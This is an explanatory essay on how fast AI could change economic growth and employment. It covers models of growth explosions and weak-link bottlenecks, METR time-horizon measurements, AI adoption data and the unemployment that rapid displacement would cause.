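### Growth that reaches infinity

Once machines do all the research, better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. This loop speeds up growth if it more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If people still have to do the production work, this requires λ/β to exceed 1. Trammell and Korinek also consider a formula in which technology multiplies all output, not just what workers can do. With α at 0.4, the ratio then only has to exceed 0.6, because capital grows by a larger percentage than technology does.

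The whole-economy estimate of one third is too low in both cases. Trammell and Korinek discuss why it could be higher for machines. As the research workforce grew, its average ability fell, and AI companies could avoid this by running many copies of their best model. Correcting for ability gives a ratio of about three fifths, which equals the lower threshold. For computer chips the ratio may be as high as 5, and for software it seems to be above 1. But the chip estimate assumes chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries, so it is probably too high.

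A simple equation describes what happens above the threshold:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+ε)

If ε is zero, output grows at a constant rate. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with output, and output reaches infinity after 1/(ε × g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If g₀ is 2 percent and ε is 1, that takes 50 years.

| Year | Growth rate | Output | Output at a steady 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
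| 0 | 2 percent | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 4 percent | 200 | 165 |
| 40 | 10 percent | 500 | 223 |
| 45 | 20 percent | 1,000 | 246 |
| 49 | 100 percent | 5,000 | 266 |

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail before year 50. By then, something it leaves out, such as energy or the time that experiments take, must have started to hold growth back. That could happen when growth is at 5 percent or at 50 percent, and the equation can't be used to predict which. The date is also very sensitive to ε. Setting ε to 0.1 moves it from year 50 to year 500.

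Calm growth statistics may not rule out a coming acceleration. In the table, an economist in year 25 would see growth of 4 percent, which is good but not unprecedented, and 20 years later it would be 20 percent. If the loop starts in AI laboratories, the warning may be even shorter, because the early gains are in research and barely show up in GDP.

### How fast the loop could run

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the loop with several research sectors. Better software speeds up research on chips, better chips speed up research on software, and higher output pays for both. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that heads to infinity in finite time.

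The six years begin only once software research is fully automated, which the simulation assumes rather than forecasts. Still, it shows that the loop may need little automation outside software research. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough.

Critics of such results doubt the standard models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible because some work has to happen in sequence. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI systems are available to analyze the results. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce an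 explosion, though perhaps later than the standard models predict.

Trammell and Korinek describe a stricter version, in which progress has a maximum speed no matter how many researchers there are. Automation then brings the economy closer to that speed but can't push growth past it. They also mention a commercial limit. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit before someone improves on it, so if improvements come every month, the investment no longer pays.

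*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that slow growth in computing power or training data could also hold back software progress. Outside software, Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that the gain from AI in a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek list experiments, regulatory approval and adoption by people as bottlenecks that would remain even with unlimited intelligence. They conclude from Jones's work that AI able to do many research tasks is more valuable than AI that is brilliant at a few.

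These limits seem strongest for medicine and weakest for software, where an experiment may need only a computer and a few hours. A fast feedback loop within AI research is therefore more plausible than an equally fast one across the whole economy.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for gradual change. It models the economy as a large set of tasks that are all necessary and hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, well below 1), so the tasks that people still do, the "weak links", limit total output.

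If machines make a share s of all tasks free and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s)^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s)^(1/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5, the two factors are 1/(1−s) and 1/(1−s)².

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
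|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Half | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

These are upper limits, and they are low for small shares of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that software, which is now about 2 percent of GDP, would make the country about 2 percent richer if it became infinitely productive and σ were 0.5. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3 and no workers changing jobs, their formula gives a gain of about 19 percent. In the same model, the gain would be 48 percent if all the displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, so more than half of the possible gain depends on workers moving.

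The choice of σ matters as much. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the value for tasks should be lower. They also note that computers' share of income in the private business sector fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computers and the rest of the economy are complements. But until recently computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so the same pattern may not hold for machines that can also do the weak-link tasks.

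Besiroglu argues that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks are never automated. The formula gives a factor of 16 with σ at 0.5 and about 7 with σ at 0.3, provided all workers move to the remaining tasks, so his range is high but not absurd. Clancy replies that annual growth depends on how long the rise takes. A sixteenfold rise means nearly 10 percent growth a year if it takes 30 years, but less than 3 percent if it takes a century.

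### The simulated paths

Jones and Tonetti first apply their model to the past, estimating that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

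They then project this process forward, assuming that automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in the private business sector, growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. On this path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show a faster version of this path, in which growth reaches 13 percent.

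Whether growth eventually explodes depends, approximately, on whether this number is above 1:

(0.5 + x/(1−σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own work, and 3 is the starting growth rate of total output. The private business sector's x of 1.7 gives 0.98, and the computer industry's x of about 4 gives 2.1. The historical economy is therefore just below the threshold, and either an x of 1.8 or a σ of 0.5 would put it above if nothing else changed. But an economy just above the threshold would still take a very long time to accelerate noticeably, so the conclusion that growth stays gradual this century is more secure than the claim that it never explodes.

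The value of x is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines did in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation is half their estimate, the advantage of machines over people in the private business sector could be as low as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and their explanation of past growth loses most of its support.

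### Coey's objections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the weak-links model as a description of the past but doubts it as a guide to AI. He makes five objections:

- New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are.
- The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular.
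- It relies on decades of old data for quantities that AI may change, such as how hard ideas are to find.
- It has no separate stock of digital workers that companies could expand by investing in them.
- Each task belongs entirely to a person or to a machine, though a machine may also make a person better at a bottleneck task.

Clancy answers the objection about bottlenecks by pointing out that companies have always had a reason to automate whatever was scarce and expensive, and growth stayed at 2 percent anyway. The historical data already include that effort. Digital workers may also change less than Coey expects, because the model counts a machine that does a whole task as capital. They would matter if they could do tasks that no machine could do before, which again depends on how fast automation advances.

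The objections about old data and AI research are harder to answer. The model's gradual path depends on the assumption that machines take over the remaining tasks at about the historical rate, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will change that rate. Davidson and colleagues have since built a model with separate research sectors, which produces a much faster path once software research is automated. Coey concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building them.

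Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that the disagreement is about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is correct within Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes when machines can do every task. But the post's case for 2030 mostly extends progress on cognitive benchmarks to physical work, with little evidence that robots will follow the same curve. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building.

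Jones has not become more optimistic about the remaining bottlenecks. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation from his summer 2026 article in which AI replaces half of all inputs but GDP rises by only 19 percent. That result implies a σ of 0.2 in the formula that assumes nobody moves.

### What fast growth would do to interest rates

Fast growth would also change interest rates, possibly before it arrived. The economist Frank Ramsey's work on saving leads to a simple rule:

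r = ρ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer enjoyment now to the same enjoyment next year. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If people expect to be much richer soon, they would rather borrow and spend now than save, so lenders can charge higher interest.

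With ρ at 1 percent, the rule gives these rates:

| Growth of consumption | θ | Interest rate | Value today of $1,000 due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1 | 3 percent | $412 |
| 2 percent | 2 | 5 percent | $231 |
| 15 percent | 1 | 16 percent | $12 |
| 15 percent | 2 | 31 percent | $0.30 |

Borrowers can pay such rates only if capital earns at least as much. In the Solow example, the return on capital reached 15.2 percent after technology doubled, but then fell as firms built more machines. Under full automation, the return need not fall. Trammell and Korinek show that households' reluctance to save would not then stop growth from accelerating. With any fixed θ, the rising return still leads them to save enough.

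Higher interest rates slow parts of the economy even while AI grows. A house or a bridge that pays for itself over 30 years looks like a poor investment when computing equipment earns 16 percent. Existing long-term bonds that pay 3 percent lose most of their value, even though the country as a whole is getting richer.

Because lenders look ahead, long-term rates should rise as soon as investors expect fast growth, so low rates are some evidence that investors don't expect it soon. The evidence is imperfect because the rule describes a typical household. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, other people would expect their own consumption to grow little and would have no reason to demand 16 percent on their savings.

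### The assumptions that decide the speed

In these models, whether growth is gradual or sudden depends mainly on how soon machines can do the last necessary tasks, including physical ones. Until then, σ determines how much the remaining tasks hold back output. If full automation takes a century, growth probably stays modest for decades, especially if σ is low. If it takes ten years, the bottlenecks disappear almost as soon as they begin to matter. The research loop can shorten this period, but only if additional AI researchers produce results faster than ideas get harder to find.

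Past growth rates cannot establish when growth might accelerate, because they come from a period when people did all the tasks machines couldn't. The assumption of gradual change is therefore well supported while many necessary tasks still need people, but has little support from theory after that.

Most of these models, gradual and explosive alike, also assume full employment. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, every worker is always doing some task, and anyone whose task goes to a machine starts another immediately and at no cost. This simplification is reasonable when machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, but much less so when they take over half of all tasks in a few years, which is when the models predict the largest gains. With σ at 0.5, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 4 if all the displaced workers find new tasks. If only half of them do,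 output still triples, but a quarter of the workforce has no job.

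## How fast AI is improving and how fast it is being used

Whether AI raises output gradually depends on how fast AI systems improve, how fast firms adopt them, and how fast output and employment respond. These speeds can differ, since AI can improve quickly while few firms use it, and many firms can use it without producing more. In late 2026, AI systems are improving very fast and their use is growing steadily, but the effects on output and jobs are still small and hard to separate from other causes.

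### Why electricity took forty years

Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose use lagged far behind its development. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920 and three quarters by 1929. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David, who described this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), linked about half of that jump to the spread of motors.

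Old factory buildings caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Owners who bought an electric motor usually put it where the steam engine had stood, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the others. But this layout often required a new factory, and an owner whose old plant still ran had little reason to tear it down.

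Firms adopting AI need much less new equipment than factories needed to electrify. An accounting firm can start using AI almost immediately, and can often switch to a better model the day its supplier releases one. But a firm that gives each employee a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same layout. If the large gains again require reorganizing work, AI could improve for years before the improvement shows up in output.

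### What AI systems can do

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon". METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do most of them too. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the people took. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At 80 percent reliability, GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes, according to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*.

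From 2019 to 2025, the horizon, meaning the length of tasks AI can finish as measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold when it doubles every seven months.

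AI progress has surprised even people who study it for a living. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. By March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

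These numbers are much less exact than they look. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. In May, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks, but METR ended its title with "getting harder to measure".

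The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, equal multiples may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model gets from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably exaggerates how fast models improved while their horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range. It matters less for recent models, whose horizons are far longer.

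### From tests to real work

METR warns against reading a horizon of eight hours as the ability to do any job for a day. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. The people it times are also new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI companies train their models largely on problems with checkable answers, so weaker results on other tasks are unsurprising.

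Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out a task on their own) succeed at its researchers' actual tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but the agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas the best models on METR's tests can manage tasks that would take a person a working week. The agents also did much better at some types of work than others, succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

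In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

How much the gap between tests and real work matters for the economy depends on whether it is growing. Windows on Theory suggests that real work may carry a constant "messiness tax". If so, a 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, which puts real work 18 months behind the tests at the latest rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. But success rates on long tasks rose quickly in the same period. Agents seem to be completing many more long tasks while their reliability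 on short ones improves slowly.

Reliability matters because someone has to check the work. If a tax return is wrong, the preparer may have to answer for it, whoever or whatever filled it in. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. An employee lets an agent try it, checks the result, and does the whole task over if the agent failed. Assuming the check catches every failure, and ignoring the cost of the agent, the employee's time changes as follows:

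| Agent succeeds | 15-minute check | 45-minute check | 90-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 percent of the time | −15 percent | +2 percent | +27 percent |
| 46 percent of the time | −38 percent | −21 percent | +4 percent |
| 80 percent of the time | −72 percent | −55 percent | −30 percent |

If checking the work takes 45 minutes, OpenAI's improvement from 23 to 46 percent turns a slight loss of time into a saving of a fifth of the time. So a model can improve for a long while without affecting a firm and then become worth using within a few months. But if the check takes 90 minutes, even a perfect agent can't save more than half the time.

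### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

In the growth models, the fastest paths begin with AI that does AI research. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of this, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside study of the question so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stresses that this share is very uncertain.

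Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that the details could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics also question METR's independence, since METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it has the same weakness as the time horizons. A doubling in one year would still be a large change, even if it went no further.

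### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which plots the Bureau's data. At that pace, about 8 percentage points a year, half of American businesses would use AI by late 2029. Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". Later figures may not be comparable either, because the Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that it now asks about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

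Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison calculates that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in recent surveys, compared with about 30 percent in February. A national average that counts every firm equally therefore understates the share of people who work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

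Other surveys produce much higher figures because their respondents and questions differ. In November 2025, about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Goldman Sachs found that 86 percent of small businesses that had been through its own training programme used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

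By the Census numbers, AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, but the comparison overstates the difference. The share of businesses using AI was 3 to 5 percent in late 2023, when the survey question was narrower, and it may take about six years to go from there to half, whereas motors took two decades. The comparison favors AI because a business counts as a user if one employee used it once in two weeks, while the figures for motors measure how much of the factory's power they supplied.

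A better comparison would be the share of work that AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. By that rough measure, AI in early 2026 was about as far along as electric motors were in 1899. But hours of use can understate the share of work AI does, because an agent can do a day's work after five minutes of instructions.

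Such agents are now spreading among big companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on profits did not rise.

### What shows up in output and jobs

Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain would be roughly half a percent a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate but far from explosive. Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this fast, but American businesses predicted their own use of AI in late 2025 almost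 exactly. Just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months and just over 21 percent did, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed.

AI has advanced furthest in programming, but its effect there shrinks between writing code and reaching users. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users, and these tasks are small-scale examples of the weak links in the growth models. Some of the new programs may also serve only a handful of users each, in which case download counts would largely miss their value.

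The clearest sign of AI's effect on the job market is among young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. It finds no such fall across the whole labour market. A gap like the one among young people can open without layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners.

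AI may not be the only cause. Most jobs that a chatbot can help with can also be done from home, and remote work makes beginners harder to train. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. Firms that went remote may therefore prefer experienced people, regardless of what AI can do. But the first version of the Brynjolfsson study, in 2025, found that the gap remained after the researchers excluded occupations suited to remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could still account for part of the gap.

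### Normal technology or new workers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates three stages: inventing better models, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. The stages move at different speeds, and people, organisations and laws limit the last one. Hospitals and banks cannot adopt a system just because it scores well on a test, since a rare mistake may kill a patient or break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept METR's curve as accurate without changing their forecast, because it measures only the first stage.

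The opposing view is that AI will spread faster because firms can take it on like an employee. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an AI agent can read a firm's existing documents, use its existing software and take instructions in plain English. Windows on Theory models AI as a growing number of added workers. If AI added the equivalent of 100,000 workers to the American economy in one year, and the yearly addition then doubled every year, the total five years later would be 6.3 million, or 4 percent of a workforce of 160 million. After ten years it would be about 205 million, more than all the human workers. AI would therefore look much like a normal technology for the first half of the decade. The doubling is an assumption, and the post acknowledges that its related estimate of how fast AI could automate tasks ignores the time firms need to adopt it.

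Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, when it had about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), published on 1 November, he estimates that about ten people with today's AI could do most of the work the council did then. He writes that AI could do 95 percent of his first job there in the 1990s, which was to track data, write short memos and draft reports, but could not do the chair's job, which consists mostly of meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

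Furman thinks a job's exposure to AI depends on the kind of work, not on seniority or talent. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are safer than senior economists at his old council, who analyse and write. He acknowledges that this is his own judgement, based on almost no data, and many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed when he first suggested it. He also separates what AI could replace from what it should, since junior staff become senior economists by doing the work it could replace. Even if he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a gap between what AI could do in an office and what the office lets it do.

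A rising share of firms using AI is consistent with either view, so the amount of work that firms hand over to it would be more informative. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to a salary. If insurers and retailers began to spend on AI at a similar rate relative to their payrolls, AI would be spreading in the way new workers would. The slower view would look more plausible if they kept paying only for a chatbot subscription per employee.

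Health care's use of AI has so far risen from 18.1 to 27.6 percent in the Census survey, slightly above the average for all businesses, even though liability and rules should hold regulated industries back longest. Much of this use could be for billing and scheduling, so a better test of the effect of regulation and liability is whether hospitals let AI make decisions that a doctor does not review.

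New firms may provide the earliest evidence because they have no old routines to rearrange, just as the builder of a new factory in 1920 had no line shafts to remove. If companies with a few employees and many AI agents start taking customers from large rivals, those rivals will have to reorganise quickly or shrink. If the start-ups hire about as many people as earlier start-ups did, then checking, selling and taking responsibility probably still need people, and output will rise only as fast as firms can rearrange that work.

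## Why the speed of displacement matters as well as its size

The third premise of the reassuring argument is that displaced workers find other work. Most growth models assume they do so immediately. In practice, moving to new work takes time, and it may take longer when millions of people have to do it at the same time.

### Search and matching

Economists usually study these moves with search-and-matching models, which Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed. In a wheat market, the price falls until all the wheat sells. But a worker needs a particular job and an employer needs a particular person, so vacancies and unemployed people exist side by side. If a share s of employed people leave or lose their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

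s / (s + f)

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to American data. About 22 percent of unemployed Americans found a job each month between 2010 and 2019. In the model, the monthly job-finding rate, f, is 23 percent and the monthly separation rate, s, is 0.92 percent, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.8 percent.

The share of searchers who find work each month, f, depends on how many people are searching and how many jobs are open. Economists use a formula called a matching function to calculate hires from these two numbers. With the formula and settings in Korinek and Jones's paper, 300 searchers and 100 openings produce about 64 hires a month, so each searcher has a 21 percent chance of finding work. If the number of searchers doubles but openings stay at 100, hires rise only to 70, and each searcher's chance falls to 12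 percent. If openings double too, the chance stays at 21 percent.

Most people also look for work similar to what they did before. In the American data, only one in seven people who found a job moved between knowledge work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and other work. A large shock to knowledge work would require many more people than usual to make that move.

### The same job losses at different speeds

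Suppose a technology eliminates the jobs of 10 percent of all workers at an even pace over T years. The displaced workers find new jobs at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, so the average search takes two years and about 39 percent of searchers find work within the first year. This is much slower than normal in the United States, but these workers have to change occupation.

Each year, job losses add 10/T percent of the workforce to the pool, and hiring removes people at half the pool's current size. The pool is largest at the end of the T years, when its share of the workforce is

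(10 percent / 0.5T) × (1 − e^(−0.5T))

If the displacement is spread over 30 years, the unemployment it adds to the ordinary level peaks at 0.7 percent, which would be hard to notice in national statistics. The peak is 5.2 percent if the displacement takes three years and 7.9 percent if it takes one. A one-year shock would therefore look like a severe recession.

Yet the total time out of work is the same whether the losses come in one year or thirty, because the average displaced worker searches for two years either way. In a workforce of 160 million, 16 million displaced workers would lose 32 million years of work. This supports the reassuring argument, because a fast transition could concentrate the same hardship into fewer years.

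But this result depends on the rate staying at 0.5 however many people are searching. Faster displacement does lasting harm only if something else, such as this rate, changes with it.

### Crowding, savings and skills

The most obvious thing to change is competition for jobs. Suppose employers elsewhere can take on displaced workers equal to at most 1 percent of the workforce each year, because new positions take time to create and new staff take time to train. (The limit is invented.)

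| Years over which 10 percent lose their jobs | Peak unemployment from displacement, no limit on hiring | Peak with the limit | Average time out of work with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 percent | 0.7 percent | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 5.2 percent | 7.3 percent | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 7.9 percent | 9.1 percent | 4.8 years |

The hiring limit makes no difference if the losses are spread over ten years or more, because employers can absorb 1 percent of the workforce a year. If the losses take three years, the limit doubles the average time out of work. After a one-year shock, the pool of displaced workers takes another seven years to shrink to 2 percent of the workforce. A real economy has no fixed hiring limit, because a large supply of workers encourages firms to expand. But if openings grow more slowly than the number of people searching, a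 fast transition causes more total time out of work than a slow one.

Limited savings and benefits make losing a job worse at any speed of displacement. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. If displaced workers find jobs at a rate of 0.5 a year, 78 percent are still searching when the benefits stop, even if the job losses are spread over thirty years. Faster displacement makes this worse when competition for the same jobs lengthens the search, and when the people who would normally help lose their income at the same time. A partner's salary can support a household through one job loss, but not if both partners did similar office work and lost their jobs together. A state's unemployment fund also comes under strain when many workers claim benefits at once.

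Someone who has been out of work for years may also fall behind in the skills their old occupation requires, and employers may start to wonder why nobody else has hired them. With a constant rate of 0.5, 37 percent of displaced workers search for more than two years regardless of T, and crowding raises that share. A slow transition also lets people retrain before they lose their jobs. A bookkeeper who expects her work to disappear in ten years can take evening classes while she still has a salary, whereas one who gets three months' notice has to pay for training out of savings.

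### How far an occupation can shrink without layoffs

Slow change also lets occupations shrink without layoffs, as people retire and firms don't replace them. The example leaves this out because it assumes that every lost job puts someone out of work.

An occupation can shrink by half without forcing anyone to look for a new job if the decline is slow enough. Suppose 3 percent of its workers retire each year. If the occupation halves over 30 years, it shrinks by about 2.3 percent a year, so retirements can cover the whole decline and firms can still hire a few young people. If firms stop hiring altogether, retirement alone halves it in about 23 years. But if it halves over three years, only about 9 of every 100 workers retire in that time, so firms have to lay off about 41 more.

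People also quit for work elsewhere. If another 5 percent a year do so, the occupation can halve in about eight years without layoffs, and halving in three years takes about 28 layoffs per 100 jobs instead of 41. But people are less willing to quit when jobs are scarce. Korinek and colleagues estimate that when the chance of finding a job falls by 10 percent, Americans' quit rate falls by about 5 percent. Fewer people therefore leave voluntarily in a downturn, when their departures would be most useful.

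Even when an occupation shrinks through retirement, the young people who would have joined it have to find other work. The gap in employment between young workers in AI-exposed occupations and their peers may be an early example. But a 22-year-old who never becomes a paralegal usually loses less than a 50-year-old paralegal who has to start again, because the younger person hasn't spent decades learning the job and has more years left to learn another.

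### Older workers and new generations

How fast workers move also depends on what the growing jobs require. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in which new technology raised demand for certain occupations. The first came after 1900, when electricity and assembly lines transformed American manufacturing, and the second after 1980, when information and communication technology (ICT) spread through offices.

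They used census records on men aged 16 to 64 and measured how exposed each occupation was to the new technology, based on the industries that employed its workers. Machinists and toolmakers were among the most exposed in the early period, and scientists, instructors and managers in the later one. They then checked whether employment and wages grew faster in more exposed occupations.

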